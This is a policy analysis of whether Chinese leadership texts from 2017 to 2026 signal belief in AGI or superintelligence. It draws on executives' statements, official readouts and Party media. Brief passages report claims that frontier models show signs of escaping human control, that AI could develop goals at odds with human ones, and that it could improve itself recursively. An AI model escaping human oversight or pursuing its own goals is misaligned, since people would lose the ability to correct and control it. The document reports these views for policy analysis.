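# What the Absence of "Superintelligence" in Chinese Leadership Texts Shows About Leaders' Beliefs

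## The question and the Chinese texts it concerns

The Chinese leadership has treated artificial intelligence as a national priority since at least 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the state, has since given speeches and led top-level Party meetings on AI. He and his colleagues talk about industry, data, security and economic growth, but almost never about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. They also hardly ever say when they expect machines to match human abilities.

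Unlike China's political leaders, the heads of its leading AI companies often talk openly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In *Does China care about AGI?*, an issue of his newsletter on Chinese industrial policy, Kyle Chan (2026) writes that this makes it even more puzzling that Beijing seems so much less interested in AGI than Washington. The question is whether the political leaders' beliefs can be inferred from their silence.

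### What the company heads say

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, the company whose cheap and capable models startled investors in early 2025. "Our destination is AGI," he told an interviewer in 2024. He went into more detail in May 2026, at a closed meeting with potential investors that lasted almost four hours. A transcript leaked in July. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, noted that DeepSeek did not officially confirm it. But Li Lei and Wen Menghua (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, a digest for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had vouched for it.

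According to that digest, Liang said that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" towards AGI and leaves aside work such as video generation. He described progress as a staircase, with step-by-step reasoning as the stair for 2025 and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) as the stair for 2026. Next come models that keep learning. After that he expects a "singularity", at which a model can do everything people can do and develops its own successor. He called this a conjecture, and he gave no date for continual learning when asked. Feng reported that transcripts went viral on mainland social media, which suggests that censors tolerate such talk, at least from a company founder.

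Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went further in September 2025. At his company's annual cloud-computing conference in Hangzhou, he said that AGI now looked inevitable and would be only the first step towards artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the full transcript, which Geopolitechs published in *Alibaba CEO*, he describes three stages. Models first learn from human writing. They then act in the world by using tools, which is where Wu placed the industry in 2025. Finally, they draw on raw data from the physical world, rebuild their own training systems and surpass people. Afra Wang (2025), in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, wrote that this was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously evangelised superintelligence, and that it departed from the industry's usual caution.

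Wu was still talking about superintelligence a year later. Li Xinma's *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (2026) reported that he planned to reach it through recursive self-improvement, in which a model finds its own weaknesses, designs experiments and trains a better version of itself. Alibaba (2026) announced that one of its models had completed 33 such cycles in a month of fully automated runs, raising its score on the Artificial Analysis benchmark from 40 to 45. Wu also forecast that machines would eventually do 99.9 percent of cognitive work, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026).

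Not every Chinese executive talks this way. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published a written debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing to build AGI. The Believer could cite Yang Zhilin of the start-up Moonshot, who called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", while the Skeptic could cite Robin Li of Baidu, who thought the best systems of the time were far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it.

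Wu sells computing capacity and Liang was talking to potential funders, so both had a commercial motive. This makes their forecasts weak evidence about the future, and they are no direct evidence about Xi. They do show that the idea is familiar in China and that people can voice it in public. Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, and Li Qiang met Yan Junjie, another founder who says he is pursuing AGI, in early 2026. It would be surprising if the leaders had never heard of the idea.

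### Why foreigners want to know

Outside China, the question matters mainly because of American policy. Chan describes a view in Washington, common among key Biden administration officials, that the pursuit of AGI resembled the race for the atomic bomb and that China would overturn the balance of power between the two countries if it got there first. This view became a key rationale for American export controls on advanced AI chips.

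Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, list other uses of the same claim. American AI companies cite the race when they ask for energy infrastructure, an end to state regulations and access to copyrighted data. Commissions and think tanks cite it when they call for a government AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the claim is false, and argue in part that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target. ChinaTalk also declared the Skeptic the winner of its debate because it saw no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon.

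If that is right, a good part of the argument for racing loses its basis. Some of it would remain, since the United States might want to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military even if Chinese leaders were not thinking about AGI at all. But the stakes are high enough to give people on both sides a reason to read the silence in the way that suits them. In September 2026, Chan Ho-Him reported in *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'* that Donald Trump and Xi were preparing to discuss the global AI race.

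### AGI, superintelligence and "general AI"

Definitions of AGI vary enough to change whether it counts as near. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe it as the point at which AI can match or outperform humans on most cognitive tasks. ChinaTalk defines it as systems that can surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains, which is already close to superintelligence. Wu's own usage changed within six weeks, although the technology had not changed that much. In September 2025 he spoke of AGI as something still to be achieved. In November, at a conference in Wuzhen, he made AGI the second of his stages and said the industry was now entering it, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025).

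Superintelligence is 超级智能 or 超级人工智能 in Chinese. Wu defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that surpasses human intelligence and can upgrade itself. The plainer definition, AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, does not specify how such a system comes about.

The main difficulty is that the official Chinese term 通用人工智能, "general AI", is ambiguous. Chinese speakers use it to translate AGI, but its first two characters mean "for general use", so it can equally mean AI that serves many purposes, such as a chatbot, rather than a single purpose, such as face recognition.

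It can be hard to tell which meaning is intended, as a case from 2023 shows. That spring, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Party's Politburo met under Xi, and the readout (the official published summary of a closed meeting) stressed the development of general AI. Some foreign readers took this as an endorsement of AGI. People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, then ran an article that contrasted general AI with "specialized" AI, which handles one kind of task. ChinaTalk's Skeptic and Chan both conclude that the Politburo had the modest meaning in mind. They may well be right, but the article is more ambiguous than they suggest. In the passage Chan translates, its author also calls general AI "strong AI", a common label for human-level machine intelligence, and says it can "generalize and make inferences in a human-like way". Liang avoided the problem in 2024 by using the English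 letters "AGI" in a Chinese sentence.

### Who speaks for the leadership

The Communist Party has authority over the Chinese government. Every five years a Party congress elects a Central Committee of about 200 voting members, which usually meets about once a year. Between those meetings the Politburo, which had 24 members when the Central Committee chose it in 2022, runs the Party. Its seven-member Standing Committee holds most of the power. Xi leads all of these bodies as general secretary. The State Council, under Li Qiang, runs the ministries and carries out the Party's decisions.

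Not everything that appears under an official masthead comes from these people. The table gives a rough order of authority, highest first.

| Text | Who issues it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Party congress report | The general secretary, for the outgoing Central Committee, every five years | Report of October 2022 |
| Decisions and resolutions, including proposals for each five-year plan | The Central Committee | Resolution on reform, July 2024 |
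| Readouts of meetings; Xi's speeches | The Politburo and its Standing Committee; Xi | Politburo readout on general AI, 2023 |
| National plans, opinions and the yearly work report | The State Council (the national legislature approves the five-year plan and the work report) | AI development plan, 2017 |
| Ministry and local documents | Single ministries, provinces and cities | Beijing city's measures on general AI, 2023 |
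| Editorials and unsigned commentaries | People's Daily and other Party organs | Commentaries after a major speech |
| Signed articles | Scholars, officials and journalists writing in the Party press | Essays in theory journals |

"Leadership texts" here means the first four rows. The order is approximate, and Xi's speeches are the hardest to place. They have no fixed formal rank, but officials at every level quote them as instructions, so in practice a sentence from Xi can outweigh a State Council plan.

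One example shows how lower-ranking texts take up a leader's speech. On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with an address, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), in which he asked four questions, beginning with "How to get along with thinking machines?" Five days later the overseas edition of People's Daily began a series in which experts discuss the four questions. In the first instalment, *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* (2026), Zhu Konglin, a professor in Beijing, talked about what people should hold on to once machines think as well as humans or better. In August the Party newspaper Guangming Daily published *在"全球合作的交响"中推动人工智能发展*, a signed article by Zhai Yun (2026), a researcher at the school that trains senior Party officials. Zhai took up a different line of the speech, on global cooperation, and wrote about AI as a partner and a source of "digital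 labour".

We cannot tell from Zhu's comments whether Xi meant what Zhu took him to mean. ChinaTalk's Skeptic is right that Party media often clarify a big announcement later, which makes the lower rows useful for interpreting the upper ones. But Zhu was giving a professor's view in answer to a reporter's question. A month before the speech, the theory journal Red Flag Manuscripts had printed a set of essays, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), in which the contributor Yang Jianlei argued nearly the opposite of Zhu. Yang wrote that people really want AI to extend human abilities, not to be a separate "mind", and that its ultimate place is as a new tool of production. Signed articles therefore exist to support both the claim that "the Party" takes thinking machines seriously and the claim that it does not.

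The word "superintelligence" also appears in lower-ranking texts. In its coverage of Alibaba's 2026 conference, Zhejiang Daily, the Party newspaper of the host province, wrote that self-improving models open up new room for imagination in the search for superintelligence (*云栖大会，看见AI"智以致用"*, 2026). Xi did not write the article and probably did not read it, but it shows that Chinese official media do sometimes mention superintelligence. In 2026 the word also appeared in some more prominent places. A claim of absence is therefore worth little unless it names the texts searched and the date of the search.

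### What a leader might believe

Chinese leaders could "believe in superintelligence" in several senses. They might think that it is possible, that it is near (say, within ten years), that whoever built it first would dominate everyone else, or that it is dangerous no matter who builds it.

People combine these beliefs in different ways. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of China's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not a sufficient one, which amounts to thinking AGI is possible but not near. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued at a public meeting in early 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical path once someone has shown that it works. A leader who agreed with Yao could expect AGI quite soon and still not care much who built it first. Wu expects superintelligence and is optimistic about it.

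The silence is most informative about whether leaders think superintelligence is near. Leaders who expected it by 2030 would have to account for it somehow in a five-year plan that runs to 2030, whereas leaders who expected it in 2080 would have no reason to mention it. The silence is therefore almost no evidence about whether they think it is possible. It could point either way on whether they think superintelligence would change the balance of power, because a government that thought being first was decisive would have reason both to rally the country and to hide what it was doing.

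The leadership does address AI's dangers. Official texts warn of loss of control (失控), the phrase for AI systems escaping human direction. ChinaTalk's Believer made a related argument that Chinese "thought leaders" who worry that AGI could threaten humanity's existence must believe in truly transformative AI. This seems right, but it shows only that they think such AI is possible, not when they expect it. The argument also does not carry over easily to the official phrase, because an official can fear losing control of something much weaker than a superintelligence, such as a software agent with access to a power grid.

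Analysts have given three explanations for why the texts do not mention superintelligence. The first is that the leaders do not expect it soon (the disbelief reading). The second is that texts of this kind would omit the subject whatever the leaders believed (the convention reading). The third is that the leaders do expect superintelligence and have chosen not to say so (the withholding reading).

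## What the leadership's own texts say about advanced AI

Ten leadership texts, issued between July 2017 and July 2026, form the core of the record on how China's rulers describe advanced AI. Three of them use the term 通用人工智能 (general AI). As far as the published texts and analysts' readings of them show, none uses either of the two Chinese words for superintelligence, 超级智能 and 超级人工智能.

The evidence for these absences is stronger for some texts than for others. The full Chinese text of Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 is public and contains none of the three terms. A full translation of the April 2025 readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has no equivalent of them either. This report relies on Chan's reading for the claim that the State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025 do not mention general AI, and on Johanna Costigan's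 reading for the same claim about the government work report of March 2026. Costigan is a writer who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the new five-year plan. DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

Two entries rest on less evidence. Analysts quote a line on AI safety from the Central Committee's decision of July 2024, but that line does not show what the rest of the long document says. The evidence on the January 2026 study session is a remark by Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July speech, and she does not quote the readout.

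The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that AGI had become a top-priority national project by 2025. A leadership text that mentioned superintelligence would have strengthened that case. The article quotes dozens of phrases from official documents, but its only quotation about superintelligence comes from Eddie Wu of Alibaba. This is some evidence that the term is absent from the leadership's texts.

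| Date | Text | Wording on advanced AI | General AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI development plan | Research on mathematical models and theories of general AI | Once, in passing |
| October 2018 | Politburo study session on AI | Scientists should enter the "uncharted zones" of AI's frontier | No |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting on the economy | Attach importance to general AI; prevent risks | Yes |
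| July 2024 | Central Committee's Third Plenum decision | Set up oversight of AI safety | Not in the line analysts quote |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | "Unprecedented" opportunities and risks | No |
| August 2025 | State Council's "AI+" opinions | A "revolutionary leap" in productive forces | No |
| January 2026 | Politburo study session on future technologies | Loss of control, not specifically of AI | Not known |
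| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Explore development paths for general AI | Yes, in one clause |
| March 2026 | Government work report | "AI+" and open-source models | No |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | Machines that begin to think; loss of control | No |

The list is not exhaustive, and it ends in July 2026. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Xi also spoke about AI safety at a national science conference a few days before the July speech. In November 2026, an article in the theory journal Qiushi discussed an "intelligence explosion", but Qiushi belongs to the Party press.

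### The first mentions, 2017 and 2018

General AI entered national policy with little notice in the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The plan mentions it once, in a call for research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of general AI.

The Jamestown Foundation combines this line with a call elsewhere in the plan for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", and concludes that general intelligence was a core research target from the start. This is a weak inference, because almost everyone in machine learning wants generalisation. A face-recognition system, for example, has to generalise from the photographs in its training data to new ones. The article is also inconsistent. It quotes the plan's mention of general AI by name, but later describes policy in 2017 and 2018 as having "stopped short of invoking" the name.

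In remarks to the Politburo in October 2018, Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI and make disruptive breakthroughs in theory and methods. Jamestown reads this as presupposing an ambition to build AGI, though it acknowledges that Xi did not use the term. But he could have said the same about fusion or quantum computing, and only a reader who already expected a reference to AGI would find one in the speech.

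### What "general AI" meant in April 2023

The Politburo met on 28 April 2023 to review the economy. In one short sentence of the readout, it said to "attach importance to the development of general AI" (要重视通用人工智能发展) and called for an innovation ecosystem and risk prevention. Heide pointed out in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that no Politburo readout had promoted general AI before. The preceding sentence, included in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, is about electric vehicles, charging stations and the power grid.

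Translators rendered the term differently from the start. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated it as AGI, which it explained as a more powerful version of current technology. Heide chose "general artificial intelligence" and listed the alternatives in a footnote.

Those who favour the modest meaning rely mainly on the People's Daily article from a couple of months later. Besides its contrast with "specialized" AI, they can cite its example of a system that combines text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to new tasks. In 2023 the best commercial chatbots were heading roughly there. The bureaucracy also behaved as if little had changed. According to the sceptic in ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, the industry ministry made general AI a focus of a funding round, but the projects it described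 were to have data centres with just 1,024 AI chips by 2025. The ministry grouped general AI with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse.

The other side can cite the words "strong AI" in the same article. In Chinese technical writing, strong AI (强人工智能) can mean much more than software with many uses. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, used it as the Chinese term for AGI. They warned that people might face major safety risks in an age of strong AI, partly because a machine's autonomous consciousness might be uncontrollable. Their co-author Gao Wen had given the lecture at the Politburo's 2018 session on AI, as ChinaTalk notes. At least one expert whom the leaders had consulted therefore used "strong AI" to mean AGI.

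Another state newspaper, Economic Daily, quoted the Politburo's sentence and defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability" (Heide's translation). Universality fits a multi-purpose tool, but autonomy and creativity are harder to explain if the Politburo meant only such a tool.

In *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, Kuo interviewed William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University, who consider the translation dispute closed. They say that the researcher Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This is good evidence of how AI specialists use the terms, but weaker evidence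 of how officials use them when drafting a readout on the economy.

Chinese scholars have not settled what "general" AI means either. Yan Hongxiu, in *论通用人工智能之"通"*, distinguishes a sense of "general" that means "not confined to one field" from one that means "resembling human intelligence". Liu Yongmou, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, complains that technical writers have no consistent definition of general AI.

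The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate makes a second argument from the People's Daily article, which placed general AI in its "early stages". He takes this as a sign that nobody in the leadership compound was "feeling the AGI". But his two arguments depend on different meanings of "general AI", so he can't use both. If the term means only multi-purpose software, the article was describing chatbots as immature and offered no view on AGI. If it means strong AI, the article did describe AGI as a long way from complete, but then a Party newspaper was discussing AGI after all. The "strong AI" reading doesn't help a believer much either, because it means the article placed AGI at an early stage.

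People who accepted the strong definition of general AI did not always draw strong conclusions from it. *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), a Chinese brokerage's note to investors published on the day of the Politburo meeting, defined general AI as machines that think like people. It then recommended seven sectors, including smart cars, smart appliances and care for the elderly.

Most likely, the drafters had ChatGPT and its successors in mind and used the researchers' name for that line of work without deciding how far it would go. If so, the phrase shows that the leaders had noticed the technology and linked it with risk early on. It is poor evidence either that they expected human-level AI or that they had considered the idea and rejected it.

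### From the Third Plenum to the "AI+" opinions

The Central Committee's next major text, the reform decision adopted at its Third Plenum in July 2024, includes a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, quote the line in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Politburo's April 2025 study session. The line is significant in a document about economic and social reform, but it does not specify a danger and could cover anything from fraud to AI escaping human control.

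At the April 2025 session, Xi called AI a strategic technology and said China must win superiority in it. He wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, along with domestic chips and software, and the whole effort to be "strongly oriented toward applications". He also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Wagner and Zhou believe this was the first time the leadership had described AI risks as unprecedented, and they found it unusual for such a readout to include a whole paragraph on safety. Xi asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies, but he named no particular technology or scenario. Wagner and Zhou think it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo discussed the most extreme risks.

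Helen Toner of Georgetown University observed that this readout does not mention AGI or superintelligence, but it also does not mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models or agents. Chinese companies were already selling such products, and Xi had met the founder of DeepSeek earlier that year, so the omission of language models does not suggest that he did not believe in them. Taken by itself, the omission of AGI from this readout is therefore weak evidence of disbelief. Toner leaves open whether the Politburo was keeping newer topics out of a public text or was not giving them much thought.

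Toner takes the choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, as a hint that the Politburo was not especially interested. Zheng is an older-generation specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition, but ChinaTalk's profile of him reports that he has for years listed three great challenges for AI, the last of which is to give machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. So he had thought about AI well beyond his specialism, though he may not have discussed this with the Politburo.

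The forum's contributors also disagree about what Xi was responding to. Kristy Loke reads the session as confirmation that China means to win through adoption rather than by racing to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thinks the leaders increasingly sensed that the United States was racing towards AGI to gain a decisive advantage over China. Both could be right. If Triolo is right, the Politburo knew the American theory that AGI would bring such an advantage well enough to worry about it, and Xi responded publicly by asking for better chips and software.

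The State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025 aim to get AI into science, industry, consumption and government, and set dated targets for adoption. They also contain some of the most sweeping language in the record: AI is to bring a "revolutionary leap" in the productive forces and deep changes in the relations of production. This is a large claim for a Marxist party, because in Marxist theory such changes move a society from one historical stage to the next.

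The Jamestown Foundation concludes that the opinions made "applied AGI" a benchmark for national modernisation. But none of the Chinese phrases it quotes from them includes 通用人工智能. The phrases refer to agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", and Jamestown added the term "AGI" as its own interpretation. Chan, who also looked for the term, compares the initiative with "Internet+", a 2015 programme to spread the internet through the economy. Still, the opinions strongly suggest that the leaders consider AI important. The State Council evidently expected it to transform the economy, and said so without comparing machines with people.

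### The general AI clause in the five-year plan

The government released the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The plan covers general AI in half a sentence. After encouraging innovation in multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), agents, robots and swarms, it adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI".

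The clause revived the 2023 dispute. In the same DigiChina forum, Triolo translated the term as artificial general intelligence and Costigan as general-purpose AI. The most dramatic account was an online post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. A commenter replied that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and might only mean AI with many uses. The original poster accepted this at first, but then pointed out that a five-year plan carries more weight than the 2017 document because its priorities usually affect which provincial leaders are promoted.

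The wording gives some support to the stronger meaning. By March 2026 China already had plenty of AI that served many purposes, so its planners hardly needed to explore paths to it. The city of Beijing had used a nearly identical phrase, "exploring new paths" to general AI, in its 2023 measures. According to the Jamestown Foundation, those paths were embodied and brain-inspired systems. Heide also found that the city's documents supported alternative paradigms and research on "intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. If the national planners meant the same thing as the city, they were treating general AI as a real goal and the technical route to it as unsettled. This would fit the common opinion among Chinese policy advisers that today's methods may not be enough.

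This does not show that the goal is a high priority. "Explore" is a cautious verb, and Triolo notes that the plan also uses it for building ultra-large computing clusters. Costigan argues that the word "pathways" suggests a longer-term aim, and that general AI was important enough for the five-year plan but not pressing enough for the government work report, which covers a single year. She seems right about priority, but her argument is less convincing as evidence of a forecast, because a government that expected AGI in 2029 could also leave it out of its tasks for 2026. The clause in the plan gives no date, so a planner could have written it whether they expected success in four years or forty.

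### Thinking machines and loss of control

Xi's language on the dangers of technology changed in 2026. According to Arcesati, he raised loss of control (失控) at the January study session while discussing future technologies as a whole. He then applied the term to AI in his speech at the World AI Conference in July. Arcesati calls the July remark Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, and thinks it matters that he made it in a public speech.

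The first relevant passage in Xi's text is a question about thinking machines, 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？ ("When machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them?"). The official English translation, "How to get along with thinking machines?", omits the word "begin". Xi was most likely describing the present rhetorically, although the Chinese could also be read as a forecast that machines will soon start to think. The three questions that follow have the same construction, and all of them concern things already happening: algorithms take part in decisions, technology strains ethics, and the digital divide widens. Xi did not suggest that machines would think better than people.

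Later he asks countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). The first Chinese adjective means "arising from within" and the second "derived". Arcesati sees the distinction as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in the design of models, and so about AI that behaves unpredictably. The rest of the passage supports her reading, because Xi mentions abuse and malicious use separately and then asks that AI remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), which suggests that bad users are not his only concern. He also calls for AI to be a "trusted tool" for humanity.

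Xi addresses loss of control itself near the end, using the Chinese pattern "the more this, the more that". He argues that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. The English version has "With AI advancing at a staggering speed", which weakens the link between the pace of AI and the urgency of those measures. Of everything in the record, this sentence comes closest to a view about where AI is going, because Xi treats the danger as growing with the pace of progress. But he does not say how fast he expects that progress to be, or what it would lead to.

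Arcesati and Lu both take the change of language seriously, but neither concludes that Xi is worried about superintelligence. Arcesati warns that "control" has meant several things in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She thinks that in this speech Xi probably did mean AI systems going wrong. But she finds it unclear whether the leaders share foreign safety researchers' concern about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match those of its makers. She reads an essay published in the Party's top theory journal the day before the speech as suggesting a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power.

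Lu focuses more on how prominently leaders discuss AI risks. Leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or give it "a dutiful nod", but Xi gave prominence to the risks and the need for early warning. Lu offers two explanations. First, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but it no longer looks distant now that those models are approaching the frontier. Second, China wants to lead on global governance, so its leaders have a reason to show foreign audiences that they have the same worries. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

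The second explanation fits a speech to foreign guests at the launch of a Chinese-led international AI organisation, but not the January session, where Xi was addressing the Politburo. If Arcesati's account of that session is accurate, at least part of the concern existed before there was an international audience to impress.

Xi had used the new wording, but state media did not yet treat it as a fixed formulation (提法, *tifa*), an approved phrase that Chinese officials and journalists repeat word for word. Xinhua's commentary on the speech, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), repeated the question about thinking machines and the phrase about inherent and secondary risks. But it omitted loss of control and replaced Xi's "always under human control" with the more familiar "secure and controllable". A short English report, Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026),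 kept human control but also omitted loss of control.

Superintelligence was a topic at the same conference. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai prepared a report titled *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (roughly, "Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence") for one of its forums. Xi's speechwriters were therefore writing for an event where other people could use the word freely.

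### Which beliefs the texts address

Of the four beliefs about superintelligence (that it is possible, near, decisive or dangerous), the texts contain the most evidence about danger, and they show growing concern. But the leaders fear AI in general, at whatever level it has reached. In the July speech, Xi also encouraged open-source development. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China points out that releasing models openly becomes riskier as they become more powerful, so Xi's encouragement suggests that he does not regard the Chinese models of 2026 as close to escaping control.

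The leaders say a good deal about competition in AI, but they do not say whether being first would be decisive. In 2018 Xi called AI a strategic lever for seizing the initiative in global technological competition, and the new five-year plan also aims to "win the strategic initiative". These statements are about AI as a whole and do not imply that the first country to build AGI would permanently dominate the others. According to ChinaTalk, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer in ChinaTalk's debate dismisses this as diplomatic rhetoric, which it may be.

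Whether the five-year plan treats human-level AI as possible depends on the translation of "general AI". If the term means AGI, the plan treats human-level AI as reasonable to look for, but if it means multi-purpose software, the leaders have not addressed the question. Under either translation, they have not addressed whether superintelligence is possible. In July Xi compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed how people live and work but did not outthink them. However, a speaker who expected much more from AI might have opened with the same comparison.

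The leadership's texts contain no statement about how near advanced AI is. Chan observes that Chinese policy documents have timelines for adopting AI but none for AI reaching a take-off point. Similarly, in the July speech Xi pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 countries over the next five years, but did not indicate what he expected AI to be able to do by then.

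## Superintelligence in Party newspapers and journals

The word "superintelligence" is missing from the leadership texts, but it appeared in a People's Daily headline on 9 January 2026. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the whole world is watching superintelligence") is a dialogue between Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. In November a writer in Qiushi, the Central Committee's theory journal, went further and raised the possibility that AI could threaten human survival.

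### Zeng Yi in People's Daily

Peng first mentioned people's enthusiasm for general AI and then turned to superintelligence. Five weeks later China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, published excerpts from the interview for foreign readers as *Superintelligence development* (2026). The editor's note gave as background an open letter, supported by some pioneers of AI, that had called for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence.

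In the excerpts, Zeng defines AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence. He describes superintelligence as a "life-like entity" that would surpass people in every respect and have its own consciousness. He says people would probably not understand many of its thoughts, which would make it harder to control. He worries that nobody knows whether it would be "superaltruistic" or "super-malevolent", and that in a system this capable, even a small mismatch with human values could lead to catastrophe.

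He thinks developers can deal with privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking their own models and fixing the weaknesses they find. But he expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, to fail on a superintelligence. He would prefer AI to develop its own empathy and moral intuition. He also wants an international body to coordinate safety, and says countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. He ends by arguing that it would be better to "slow down a bit".

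The dialogue is relevant to the dispute over "general AI". Peng's question uses the official term, and Zeng places AGI one step below superintelligence, so the term is very unlikely to mean multi-purpose software here. People's Daily therefore printed the term in its strong sense two months before the five-year plan came out, but a specialist's usage does not establish what the planners meant.

Zeng's definition of superintelligence is unusually demanding because it requires consciousness, which a machine could lack even if it outdid the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An official who learned the word from Zeng might think superintelligence is much further away than one who learned it from Eddie Wu of Alibaba, who expects it to develop from today's models.

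The views in the interview are clearly Zeng's own. On 4 July he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction, according to a report by the news site Guancha, *"AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在"* (2026). People's Daily gave him space and had a staff commentator ask the questions, which is more than tolerating his views but less than endorsing them. China Daily added a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily its own, and its opinion page certainly did not commit itself to the February headline, "Better slow than sorry". In September, when American AI executives called for slower progress, the page ran *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), a piece with nearly the opposite message.

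### One sentence in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026, in its 22nd issue of the year, Qiushi published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan (青原). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan also writes that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations, and major risks to human survival could even emerge.

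The passage on survival is one sentence of about 70 characters in an article of more than 3,000. Neither of the Chinese words for superintelligence appears anywhere in the article. The sentence comes near the end of a paragraph on risks that cross borders. Qing Yuan first lists faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate conflicts. The sentence on survival follows, beginning with "even more alarming" (更令人警惕的是). Qing Yuan ends the paragraph by saying that no country can handle such risks alone.

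Qing Yuan makes related claims one paragraph earlier, describing advanced agents as showing "continuous self-evolution" and arguing that the usual tests cannot predict the limits of their abilities. But most of the article concerns diplomacy. Qing Yuan complains of slow negotiations, fragmented institutions and unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. The remedies include better safety technology, help for poorer countries, red lines, and enough room for industry to experiment, but Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow AI development. Qing Yuan also repeats, almost word for word, Xi's July demand for AI to remain under human control.

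The threat to human survival therefore supports the argument, because a more frightening shared danger strengthens the case for global governance and makes export controls look worse. Qing Yuan may well believe in the danger, but a writer who wanted to promote the new Chinese-led AI organisation would have had a reason to mention it anyway. The timing also suits a diplomatic purpose, since the issue came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen.

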